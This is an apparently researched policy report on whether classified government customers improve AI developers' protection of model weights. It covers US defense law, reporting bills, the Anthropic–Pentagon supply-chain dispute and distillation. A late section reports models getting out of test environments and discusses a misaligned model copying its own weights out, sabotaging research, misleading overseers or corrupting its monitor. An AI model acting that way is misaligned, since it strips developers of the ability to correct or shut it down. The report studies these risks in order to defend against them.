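By October, Anthropic was more positive. It had tested its work in prototype environments to find out how much strict security would reduce productivity, although it had done little on physical security. It planned to run some finished models in isolated environments "in the near future" and had begun using some of the necessary controls. It said it had set the new data-center goals because it was building more of its own data centers, and that the long-term projects were preparation for a time when the world's best-resourced attackers may target the company.

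Anthropic's public security goals became broader in the seven months after it lost the Pentagon as a customer. This is weak evidence against the idea that the contract was sustaining its security, because it concerns one company over a short period and goals don't measure how hard the weights are to steal. Anthropic also redacts parts of the roadmap. Habits and tools from earlier classified work could have outlasted the contract, and the company may have wanted to stay ready for government customers while it fought the exclusion in court.

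Much else changed in 2026, including the abilities of Anthropic's models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI kept or gained classified work that year and strengthened their commitments too. A cause that affects all four companies is more likely, since Anthropic lost this work and the other three didn't. But four companies are too few to measure the effect of any one cause.

### Other reasons to protect weights

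Every developer wants to protect its trade secrets, whether or not it has government customers. Insiders are a danger even at Google, which is widely considered a leader in security. Thiergart mentions a Chinese engineer who left the company with more than 500 documents about chip designs.

This motive probably explains much of basic weight security, but it is weaker for protection against states. A company would lose money if a state stole its model, but the public would bear much of the harm from any attack that followed. Gekker and colleagues want public investment in security measures that individual companies "cannot justify commercially". A classified customer could in principle pay for some of these measures, so its influence would be most valuable above SL3. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have gone beyond that level.

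Voluntary safety frameworks are the best-documented cause of improvements in security. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the research organization METR, lists twelve developers with such frameworks and identifies protecting weights as a common element. The list includes Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, which are unlikely to have classified US customers. Their frameworks suggest that a developer can commit to weight security without doing classified work, although they don't show how well either company keeps its commitments.

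The frameworks spread quickly. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. They note that most such efforts are voluntary, though a few governments are turning some of the practices into law. GovAI describes the frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Legislators partly wrote into law what companies had already said they would do, so the influence of the laws is hard to separate from the influence of the voluntary promises.

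Law has affected what companies publish. xAI released its December 2025 framework one day before SB 53 took effect. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how its practices fit new legal requirements, including California's and the EU's. The RAISE Act doesn't take effect until January 2027, so at most it has influenced companies that are preparing for it.

It is less certain that these laws have improved the security itself. xAI made the same claim about non-state attackers in August and December 2025, so the measures it added to the document may already have existed. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists encrypted weights, approval by several people and restricted outgoing connections, but readers can't tell from a list written to show compliance when or why the company introduced these measures. OpenAI cites the commercial standards ISO 27001 and SOC 2 for its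 security program and no defense standard, although it had signed its classified agreement three months earlier.

Cyber threats are the best explanation for the upgrades in the summer of 2026. Both causes OpenAI gave were about models that can hack. Outside attackers can use such models, and a developer's own model may attack the systems it runs on. Anthropic also reports sophisticated efforts to misuse its models for espionage, and it plans to record and analyze all important AI development inside the company by January 2027. These dangers affect the development systems directly, whereas a classified customer's requirements mostly apply only to the customer's own system.

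### How much credit classified customers deserve

The developers made at least seven changes to their published security commitments between February 2025 and October 2026. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI each made two, counting updates that only added examples, and OpenAI made one. No company has publicly attributed any of these changes to a classified customer. Only xAI's adoption of the contractors' standard looks like a result of defense work, and it has at least two other possible causes. OpenAI's upgrade was probably the most expensive of the seven, and it had clear causes other than defense work.

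The lack of public evidence does not prove that classified work has no security benefit, because companies may be unable to discuss what an agency told them. Anthropic's policy lists national security restrictions among its reasons for redacting reports. A classified warning could have led a developer to replace a vulnerable device or watch an employee more closely without anyone outside the company hearing of it. Former intelligence officials may also have brought useful habits to the companies that employ them, although a developer can hire such people without a classified contract.

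Classified customers probably account for less than a tenth of the recent security improvement on developers' own systems, and the public evidence is also compatible with no effect. This estimate is a judgment based on dates and stated reasons rather than a measurement, and the share could be higher at xAI than at the other three developers.

If classified customers accounted for a tenth of the security improvement, that would roughly offset the extra risk of the classified copy. In the invented example, suppose that all causes together halve the yearly risk to the development copies, from 20% to 10%, and that classified customers account for one of those ten percentage points. The total risk would be 11% without those customers and 10.9% with them, including the risk to the classified copy.

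## Laws and contracts that would require protection of the weights themselves

Classified customers have so far done little to improve developers' own security, partly because the rules for classified work were written to protect the government's information. But the government could go beyond those rules and require developers, as a condition of sale, to protect the weights on every system where they keep them. In December 2025 Congress ordered the Department of War to do roughly this. A year later, the order does not appear to have placed a binding duty on any developer.

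### What Section 1513 covers

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Defense Department to develop a framework of physical and cybersecurity standards for the AI systems it acquires. The department must then amend its procurement rules so that contractors have to follow the framework. The section is part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly law that sets defense policy.

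The law explicitly counts model weights as covered technology. It also counts source code, training data, and details of the methods and algorithms used to develop a system, so it covers the algorithmic secrets that Thiergart considers harder to guard than weights. The duty applies to any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts covered technology under an agreement with the department.

The authorization rules set the level of security by how sensitive the government's information is. Under Section 1513, security must instead be proportional to the national security or foreign policy risks of someone stealing or tampering with the technology itself. A model that the government uses only to summarize press releases could therefore need strong protection, because a thief could use it for something else.

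The law also requires the framework to prioritize the AI systems that would most interest the most capable attackers. The framework's strictest requirements must provide protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems." No other US law comes as close to requiring state-grade security for weights. Similar protection could still leave gaps, since the rules for national security systems do not require a hardware limit on outgoing data. Congress allowed the department to add components designed for highly capable AI, so the department could require such a limit.

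Congress also gave the department a reason to hold back by requiring it to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development and deployment against the security benefits before imposing requirements. Some such test is sensible, because a rule that halted a developer's research would also harm national security. But the department would notice a delayed model immediately and might never learn of a theft that the rule had prevented, so officials who want new models quickly will probably give more weight to the delay.

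### A tuned model and its commercial original

Suppose a developer trains a general model, sells it commercially, and tunes a copy for military use. The department buys only the tuned copy. The original, or base model, stays on the developer's systems, where a foreign intelligence service would have the best chance of stealing it.

The law clearly covers the variant, including the copy that the developer keeps. Whether it covers the base model depends on how one reads the definition of covered technology, which includes "all associated components involved in the development and deployment lifecycle" of the acquired system. The variant's training started from the base model's weights, so they were at least as involved in its development as the data and algorithms that Congress lists. It would also be strange to protect the tuning data but not the weights that supply most of the variant's abilities.

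The theft of a developer's commercial model would put the department at risk too, because a state that had the base model could practice attacks on it and then try them on the department's variant. A developer could still argue that such a theft is its own problem, because the law mentions the weights "of the trained" system, meaning the one the department bought. It could also argue that the framework is supposed to reduce risks to the department from using AI, and that the requirements must be narrowly tailored.

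The broader reading is therefore more convincing, but the department will write the regulations and could choose the narrower one to spare developers the expense.

Even the broader reading does not cover a model the department has not bought. A developer's newest model, still in internal testing, is not a component of any acquired system, yet it may be the one a rival state most wants. If the department bought the model six months later, it would have been exposed for those six months before the duty to protect it began.

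A developer that sold only through an integrator might escape the duty, because Congress defined a covered entity as a company with its own agreement with the department. The regulations could prevent this by making the integrator pass the duty on. Claude reached many classified users through Palantir, but Anthropic also had a direct agreement.

| Weights | Does Section 1513 apply? |
|---|---|
| Tuned variant on the department's systems | Yes |
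| Developer's own copy of the variant | Yes, if the developer has an agreement with the department |
| Base model behind the variant | Probably, but the regulations could exclude it |
| Model sold only through an integrator | Unclear, because the developer may not be a covered entity |
| Newer model that the department has not bought | No |
| Model that only another department has bought, such as Energy | No |

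The last row leaves out some important copies of model weights. Los Alamos belongs to the Department of Energy, so OpenAI's installation of o3 there would not by itself bring the model under Section 1513.

### A year without a rule

Congress set no deadline for the framework or the regulations. The only fixed date was June 16, 2026, the deadline for the department's progress report to Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026). *Binders won't stop bullets*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, later noted that this deadline had passed and that the framework's content was now what mattered. The department does not appear to have published the report, the framework or a draft rule.

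On July 13 the department also suspended the second phase of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a program that checks contractors' own networks. Starting November 10, that phase would have required many contractors to undergo independent assessments (Alspach, 2026, *CMMC*). The framework was supposed to extend CMMC, because Congress had told the department to build on existing security programs as far as feasible and had named CMMC as one of them.

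Contractors still have to meet the underlying security requirements and can still be asked to assess themselves. They will not need a certificate from an outside assessor, according to Wakeman (2026) in *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day 'reform' review*. The loss of the outside check is serious for weight security because defense contractors have a poor record of assessing themselves and few outsiders can see how a developer stores its weights.

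The department's reason for the halt was the burden on small suppliers, which has little to do with AI developers. *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits* (Stone, 2026) reported that industry executives had warned the program was driving small suppliers out of military work. *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (SC Media, 2026) cites a cost of more than $7 billion for small businesses. A company that spends billions on data centers can afford an assessor, so the department could drop the certificate for small machine shops and keep one for frontier developers.

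A task force had 60 days, until about September 11, to recommend reforms. The review was still under way on August 31, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program* (2026). No outcome seems to be public.

The halt does not repeal Section 1513, and the department could put AI security requirements directly into its procurement rules. But such rules can take years to finish. Crowell & Moring trace CMMC to the defense act for fiscal 2020, and the department finished the rules for it only in autumn 2025, almost six years later. At the same pace, binding rules under Section 1513 would arrive in late 2031.

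The department's wider AI strategy makes a strict, early rule less likely. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) quotes the department's position that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." The department has also set up a "Barrier Removal Board" to deal with anything that slows AI down. Kraus sees cybersecurity as an exception on which the Pentagon and Congress seem to agree, because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth includes secure use in his definition of responsible AI. That agreement may not extend to weights, since the department can use a model securely on its own networks while the developer's copies remain easy to steal.

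Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that lobbied for Section 1513, argues that procurement requirements give vendors an incentive to guard against model theft. Crowell & Moring think the rules could also become a de facto standard outside defense. Both effects are plausible once contractors know what they have to do. Until then, developers have a reason to follow the department's plans but little reason to build protections, because they could spend a great deal on the wrong ones.

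### Guidance, reporting duties and the civilian clause

Section 6601 of the same act addresses theft by states more directly. According to Kraus, it directs the National Security Agency's AI Security Center to develop guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by nation-state adversaries. The NSA knows more than almost anyone about how such attacks work. Developers could use its guidance whether or not they sell to the government, but they would have no duty to follow it. The department could create such a duty by making the guidance the strictest tier of the framework under Section 1513.

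Two Senate bills from 2026 would require developers to report thefts of model weights. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, introduced in June, would require a company that supplies a frontier model to the department to report a theft within 72 hours of discovering it. The duty would also cover credible evidence of an attempted theft and cases in which a model tries to copy its own weights out. The department would then have seven days to tell the armed services committees of Congress.

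Gillibrand's bill covers the base model better than Section 1513 does. Its reporting clause would apply to any model that the contractor has "developed, trained, fine-tuned, hosted, or provided." That would include theft of the commercial original or of an unreleased model that the department had never seen. The clause would also go into existing contracts within 90 days of the bill becoming law.

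In October, Gillibrand and Senator Jim Banks put forward a second bill, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. According to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026), it would apply to companies that have AI deals worth $100 million or more with the department, subject to further conditions. They too would have to report a theft of weights within 72 hours. They would also have to describe their security measures, disclose who has access to the weights, and certify at least every 90 days that this information is still correct.

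The disclosure about access could matter more than the reports of theft. The department learns nothing from clearances about an uncleared storage engineer who can copy a developer's newest model. Under this bill, it would learn how many such people there are and could ask why. But a foreign state that stole the records would have a list of people at several companies to bribe or threaten.

Neither bill's reporting duty would require developers to protect their weights to any particular level, and the second bill's security guidance would be voluntary. The duty to report also starts only when a company discovers a theft, and state hackers are good at avoiding detection. It could give companies a reason to monitor less, because they wouldn't have to report thefts they didn't detect.

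The duty would still be useful, because mandatory reports would help the department and Congress decide how strict a rule under Section 1513 should be.

The civilian side of the government has moved faster. A new General Services Administration (GSA) clause, which took effect on October 19, 2026, covers contracts for chatbots, AI agents and similar products that handle government data. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, by the law firm Wiley, describes the clause's aim as safeguarding that data, which is a different goal from protecting model weights. Contractors must report a material violation to the government within 72 hours. The clause does not apply when a contractor uses a language model only on its internal systems.

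GSA's clause shows how a buyer can impose terms on a developer it has no contract with. The main contractor must pass the terms on to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy or operate the language model that processes the government's data, and must document their compliance. The terms also override the vendor's standard conditions. A clause with the same structure that required protection of the weights would close the gap in Section 1513 for models sold through integrators.

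| Measure | Status | What the developer must do | Which weights it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1513 | Law, but no public rule | Nothing yet; later, meet security standards | Those of acquired systems, and probably their base models |
| Section 6601 | Law | Nothing | Those of advanced AI in general |
| Gillibrand's bill | Introduced in June 2026 | Report thefts and attempts | Those of any model the contractor develops |
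| Banks and Gillibrand's bill | Proposed in October 2026 | Report thefts and disclose who has access | Those of contractors with large AI deals |
| GSA's clause | In force since October 2026 | Protect government data | None directly |

The bills' best chance may be the next defense authorization act, because most successful federal lawmaking on AI has happened in these yearly acts, according to Kraus. According to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), the full House had passed its version for fiscal 2027 by mid-October 2026, but in the Senate only the Armed Services Committee had acted. A November budget summary by the Senate Appropriations Committee's Republicans, *Defense, 2027*, still cited the act by its Senate bill number, and there was no sign of a final act by the end of that month. It is unclear whether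 a final act would include either proposal.

### How much bargaining power the department has

Without waiting for new regulations, the department could write a duty to protect weights into its next agreement with each developer and refuse to buy from any company that does not accept it. Whether this would work depends on what a developer would lose by rejecting the duty.

The direct loss of revenue would be small. The contracts the department announced with four frontier developers in 2025 were worth up to $200 million each, while one of the four, Anthropic, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune. No company would rebuild its training clusters for $200 million. A company might build a separate, well-protected system for the military version of its model, but the development copies would be no better protected than before.

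The department can also press a developer in ways that do not depend on the size of the contract. It can damage the developer's reputation with other customers and restrict what the department's many contractors buy. Having several suppliers also gives it bargaining power, because it can drop one without losing access to frontier AI. It would lose this advantage if all the developers rejected the same demand, which is more likely with an expensive security standard than with a term that only one company dislikes.

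Developers resist strict measures to protect their weights because of the expense and delay, not because they object in principle. A buyer that paid for the measures, or gave developers several years to introduce them, might therefore have more success than one that only made threats.

### What the department demanded from Anthropic

The dispute with Anthropic is the best evidence of how the department uses its bargaining power. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the company had already received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025, Claude was authorized for work at FedRAMP High and at IL4 and IL5. Anthropic's own weight protections were not designed to stop attacks by states, so a developer can evidently satisfy the department's rules for classified work without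 protecting its own copies against a foreign intelligence service.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the department began negotiating over the use of Claude on GenAI.mil. The department wanted Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop all but two, which covered lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered that every department contract for AI services include a term allowing any lawful use.

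On February 24, Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders and gave them three days to accept. If they refused, he would either declare the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production, to make it provide its services without the restrictions. Anthropic's head of policy told the court that Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at the meeting and did not say that the models were unsafe, insecure or open to compromise. The government did not dispute this account.

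Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Anthropic was formally designated a supply-chain risk in early March.

#### The two sides' arguments

The department's case is about who controls military decisions. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over operations. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, wrote in a memorandum that the company had asked for a role in approving operations, and that one of its executives had questioned the use of Claude during an active operation. The department also pointed out that Claude had refused tasks for government users. A commander who depends on a model needs to know that it will work, and might reasonably avoid a supplier that disagrees with the mission.

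Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons without human supervision, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. It said it had never objected to any particular military operation, and it offered to help the department switch to another supplier. It also showed that it could not change or shut down a model once the department had it. The company believed the government was punishing it for its public statements about AI safety.

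In the memorandum, Michael treated Anthropic itself as the security threat, warning of hidden backdoors and of the company disabling or altering Claude during a war. The court's description of the memorandum includes no concern that a foreign state might steal Claude's weights.

This silence may mean that officials were satisfied with Anthropic's security or that they discussed it in classified meetings. Still, the department was prepared to lose its main classified AI supplier over the terms of use, and there is no public sign that it made a comparable demand about weights. The January order also shows that the department can put the same term into all its AI contracts when it considers the term important enough.

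#### The rulings

Hegseth had used two laws, and the challenges went to different courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair process before acting, and failed to show that the company met the legal definition of a supply-chain risk, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary." She agreed that the department could choose its suppliers but overturned the wider measures, including the ban on business with military contractors.

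Lin also doubted that the government believed its own argument. The day after the designation, Michael had written to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, and agencies were discussing working with the company on its Mythos model.

The second law sets a broader test, letting agencies exclude a supplier because of what "any person" might do to a product. In April, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the exclusion while the case continued. Its judges called the harm to Anthropic a "relatively contained risk" to one company's finances, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. On September 25, the same panel upheld the exclusion two to one.

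In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority relied on the fact that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, which had sometimes stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The argument over the overseas operation had also left the department unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. The majority rejected the retaliation claim because, in its view, the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

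The exclusion remains in force. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still pending in November (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

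#### What the dispute means for a weight-security clause

If the September ruling stands, the department will have more power to insist on any term it considers essential. CCIA, a technology industry association, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. The department could try to use the same power against a developer that refused to protect its weights.

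The law would be an imperfect fit for weight theft. It concerns people who might sabotage a product, extract data or otherwise tamper with it in order to spy on, disrupt or manipulate its use. A thief who only copies the weights does not interfere with the department's own model. But an intruder who can copy the weights may also be able to alter them before delivery, and the department could base its case on that risk.

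A company would take the threat seriously, because the designation hurt Anthropic far more than losing one contract would have. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Even so, Anthropic kept its two restrictions because it considered them a matter of principle. A company would probably be more flexible about security measures that it already wants in some form.

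Harsh use of this power could also drive developers away from government work. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic, in its request for a rehearing, argued that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. A developer that shares this fear may choose not to sell to the military, and procurement rules would then not apply to it.

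Section 1513 will not apply to Anthropic, however capable its models are, if the company has no remaining agreement with the department. Vincent reported that in September Michael expected to finish moving classified work off Anthropic's models by the end of the month. The NSA, which is part of the department, could bring Anthropic back under the section by buying one of its models. Otherwise, the exclusion has put one of the leading developers outside a law meant to protect model weights.

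### Routes that do not depend on purchasing

The government could also protect weights without being a customer. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has proposed a national sprint in which government and industry would work together to make SL5, the highest level of weight security, achievable. This suits the problem better than a contract clause, which cannot oblige a developer to install chips that nobody makes yet or use detection methods that researchers have not invented. Much of the work needed to reach SL5 would benefit every developer, so no single company has enough reason to pay for it.

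A sprint would also aim to secure the systems where developers train and store their models, whether or not those developers have classified customers. But it would not require anyone to use the resulting measures, and developers could decide that working in isolated enclaves was too slow. A sprint would therefore work best alongside a rule like the one Section 1513 calls for, which would require companies to adopt the publicly funded measures for their most dangerous models.

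The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is narrower. It calls for technical standards for high-security AI data centers that could resist attacks by the most capable states. These centers are for military and intelligence work, so they would mainly protect government data and the classified copies of models. A developer's own clusters would benefit only if the developer chose to build to the same standards or rented space in a center that met them. Clear standards would still help companies planning new data centers.

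The partnerships under the June 2026 security memorandum are another direct way to protect the weights, and they could start sooner because they don't require new buildings or technology. Like the NSA's guidance, they are voluntary for companies.

A general law would avoid the limits of both purchasing and voluntary help. It could require every developer whose models pass a capability threshold to protect the weights from the start of training. This would cover base and unreleased models, as well as companies that refuse or are barred from government work. The state laws on frontier AI apply to developers regardless of their customers, but they mainly require companies to publish their safety practices and report incidents.

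The federal government can act on a developer's models directly, without a contract, as the Commerce Department did with its sudden June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A security rule with published standards and time to comply would be less disruptive, but the government would have to write the standards first. Section 1513 already assigns that work to the Defense Department.

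## Whether the resulting security makes AI safer

The fifth premise is that AI would be safer if the first four held and a developer with classified customers had weights that no foreign intelligence service could steal, even after accounting for the drawbacks of achieving that security. Some of those drawbacks come from strict security in general. Others come from classified work, and a developer could avoid them by securing its weights another way.

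### Misuse with and without the weights

Thieves can run a stolen model without its safeguards, so preventing theft limits how many people have a copy without them. *Implications of the AI security gap*, by a member of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, argues that the intelligence services best able to steal a model would not want terrorists to have it either. They would probably guard their copy, so a developer that can stop criminals but not states would still prevent the widest spread.

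This benefit is most certain at the lower security levels, but classified customers would matter mainly at higher ones. Keeping a model from a capable state is still worthwhile, because the state could use it for cyberattacks or lose its copy to another thief.

Many attackers don't need the weights, however. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that used a commercially available model in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. Developers have to catch such misuse by monitoring their customers, and Toner (2026) told the Senate in April that they must balance this monitoring against keeping their products easy to access.

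Attackers can also imitate a model by distillation. A White House memo from April 2026, quoted by Defense One (2026), says the copies do not match the original's full performance but appear comparable on some benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. The memo also says imitators can remove the original's safety protections, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation* reports that Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Each account averaged about 670 exchanges, which a busy customer could easily reach.

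Weight security does not stop distillation. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) points out that distillation requires entirely different defenses, such as limits on how much each user can ask. Those defenses are weak too. Some developers show users only a summary of a model's reasoning, which should give imitators less to learn from. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that, after further training, imitation models did about as well with the summaries as with the full reasoning. The experiments used small imitation models, so they do not show that anyone can copy a frontier model this way.

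A rival would still gain more from stealing a model's weights than from imitating the model through distillation. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* notes that distillation at scale takes substantial computing power, while a thief needs only enough to run the finished model. Securing the weights of a model on public sale therefore forces rivals to use a method that takes more computing power and produces a weaker copy. It is unclear how much this delays them. RUSI notes that some open models, which anyone can download, are approaching the leading closed ones in tests of hacking ability.

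### How developers would use a protected lead

A developer that is ahead of foreign rivals can slow down to test a dangerous model without losing its lead, but only if nobody steals the model in the meantime. Suppose the developer is eight months ahead and wants to spend three of them on testing. It will still be about five months ahead afterward if the weights stay secure. But if a rival state steals them in the first month, the lead is gone, and the developer's own government has a reason to press it to move faster.

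Concern about losing such a lead is an old argument for security. Situational Awareness' essay *Lock Down the Labs* (2024) argued that the leading US labs treated security as an afterthought and were in effect handing their key secrets to the Chinese Communist Party. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe how the US might regulate frontier AI at home without fearing that others would overtake it, at least in the short term, if it kept its lead through export controls on chips and very strong protection of weights.

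Research ideas can leak even if the weights do not. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated threats other than hacking, such as spying through people and exploiting weaknesses in company staff and procedures, as highly feasible for attackers at every level. Limits on outgoing data will not stop an employee from giving away an idea in a casual conversation. The Apollo researcher expected that if AI advanced quickly, several other groups would be less than a year behind the leader anyway. If so, weight security would protect a fairly short lead.

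A secure lead could also encourage racing. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, a forum post, points out that if the loser can steal the winner's model, winning is worth less and losing is less bad. To illustrate, let *q* be the chance that the loser steals the model, *V* the value to a state of being the only one with it, and *L* the harm to that state if only its rival has it. If theft puts the two states level, each state's stake in winning is (1 − *q*)(*V* + *L*). If better security lowers *q* from 80% to 20%, the stake quadruples.

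Jordan's *Securing AI Labs could actually make things worse* considers the two extremes of security. Nobody would have a commercial or military reason to pay for training a model that anyone could steal. If theft were impossible, whoever built the most powerful AI first could dominate everyone else.

The first extreme describes the present poorly, since developers spend billions on training while their security is at about SL3. Weak security has not discouraged them, so better security may not add much to an already intense race. The calculation also leaves out the effect of theft on the leader, which can't slow down if it expects to lose its advantage anyway. Nobody has measured either effect. The forum post presents racing only as a plausible side effect and does not claim that weight security does more harm than good.

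Developers used their lead in different ways in 2026. In August, OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because of its hacking ability. That month, Anthropic said its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both decisions may have been right, because the models differed, but neither company had to justify its choice to a regulator.

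Weight security also doesn't reduce competition between US developers, who build their own models and don't need to steal each other's. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) cites the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. A developer that slows down may lose customers to a domestic rival even if China can't steal its weights.

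### Keeping a misaligned model contained

Many defenses against thieves, such as isolated networks and limits on outgoing data, also work against a model that tries to copy itself to a computer outside the developer's control. Such a copy would be dangerous because the developer could not correct it or switch it off.

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all had models that got out of their test environments. These incidents show that ordinary test environments do not reliably contain current models, although reaching a system that should be off limits is easier than copying terabytes of weights.

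A misaligned model could do a lot of harm without leaving the developer's servers. Developers use their models to write code and do research, so such a model could sabotage that work or mislead the people who rely on it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) therefore recommends weight security against theft, and better monitoring, control and alignment against misaligned AI agents.

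Foreign attackers might also switch from stealing models to tampering with them. The Apollo researcher thinks corrupting a model, or the system that monitors it, is much easier than stealing the weights from a well-protected network. Such a network can restrict what leaves, but large amounts of data have to enter it for training and experiments.

Strict security can slow down the research that would make models safer. Much of this research involves testing safety methods on the most capable model available, so many people need access to it. Under tight security, they would wait for approvals, run fewer kinds of experiments and see fewer of their colleagues' results. The Apollo researcher thinks this might hurt safety research more than other research, but still considers it worth accepting for a technology that could cause extreme harm. That seems right for securing the few systems that hold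 the weights, but it is less clear for rules that would keep whole teams away from a model.

### Checking an agreement between states

Suppose two states agree to run their most capable models only with certain safeguards. Inspectors can watch the data center where a model runs, but this proves little if copies exist elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep the weights in one closely monitored data center. Protection against theft also helps because neither state can promise how a thief will use a stolen copy.

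Some of the hardware could both protect weights and help a state show how its chips are being used. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of chips (128, for example) with fast connections to one another but only a slow connection to the outside. The slow connection could carry a model's written answers but not the far larger updates that chips exchange during training. A state could use this to show that its chips were not taking part in a large training run spread over many such groups. The limits on outgoing data that protect weights work in a similar way.

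However, inspectors need access, and classified facilities are among the last places a government would let foreign inspectors enter. A government might let them count chips and install cameras in a commercial data center, but it would be very unlikely to allow this in a room accredited for its most sensitive intelligence. Moving frontier AI into such rooms could therefore make the weights more secure but also make it harder to verify compliance with an agreement.

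Better technology could reduce this conflict. A protected area on a chip might let both sides test a model without revealing their secrets to each other. But Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that most of the methods they examined needed years of research, and that existing chips might not be secure enough against states. Their main substitute for the missing technology is more physical access, which classified facilities restrict.

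### What outsiders and developers can no longer see

Classified work reduces what the public can learn about how the government uses AI. The Intercept had to sue to obtain the Pentagon's 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Biddle (2026) reports in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that the lawsuit produced more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. One contract covered OpenAI's deployment on classified networks, and in September The Intercept was still waiting for the other companies' equivalent contracts.

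The government has also kept its plans for testing new models private. In August 2026 the White House completed a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models but decided to share the details only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Officials showed companies the final document at a meeting and did not let them scan or photograph it. The framework had no process for publicly reporting incidents that models cause before their release, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). That is a serious omission, because unreleased models caused the Hugging Face break-in.

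Semafor's milder explanation for the secrecy is that the government does not yet have a developed method to hide. Even if that is true, outside researchers can't help improve a method they can't read. The framework applies to developers whether or not they have classified customers, so classified contracts did not cause this secrecy. But the contracts may make the secrecy harder to resist, because a company that depends on security agencies for business has less freedom to criticize them.

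The government's AI testers may be losing their independence. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that officials at the testing center, an independent part of the Commerce Department, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Outsiders have less reason to trust a favorable result if the people who judge a model answer to the officials who want to use it.

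Classified deployment can also prevent developers from monitoring how their models are used. Anthropic could not see how the government used Claude on classified networks, so it could not have noticed a pattern of misuse there. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that both companies have developed ways to monitor business customers without storing their data. A similar system could run inside a classified network, but someone with a clearance and the authority to act on its warnings would have to read them.

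### The Pentagon's request for "minimal refusal rates"

Protecting a model from theft does not restrain its owner or its legitimate customers, and customers may want fewer safeguards. Through a lawsuit, The Intercept obtained an updated contract in which the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a special version of its technology with "minimal refusal rates" (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). The contract, labeled P00003, expanded OpenAI's 2025 agreement with the department.

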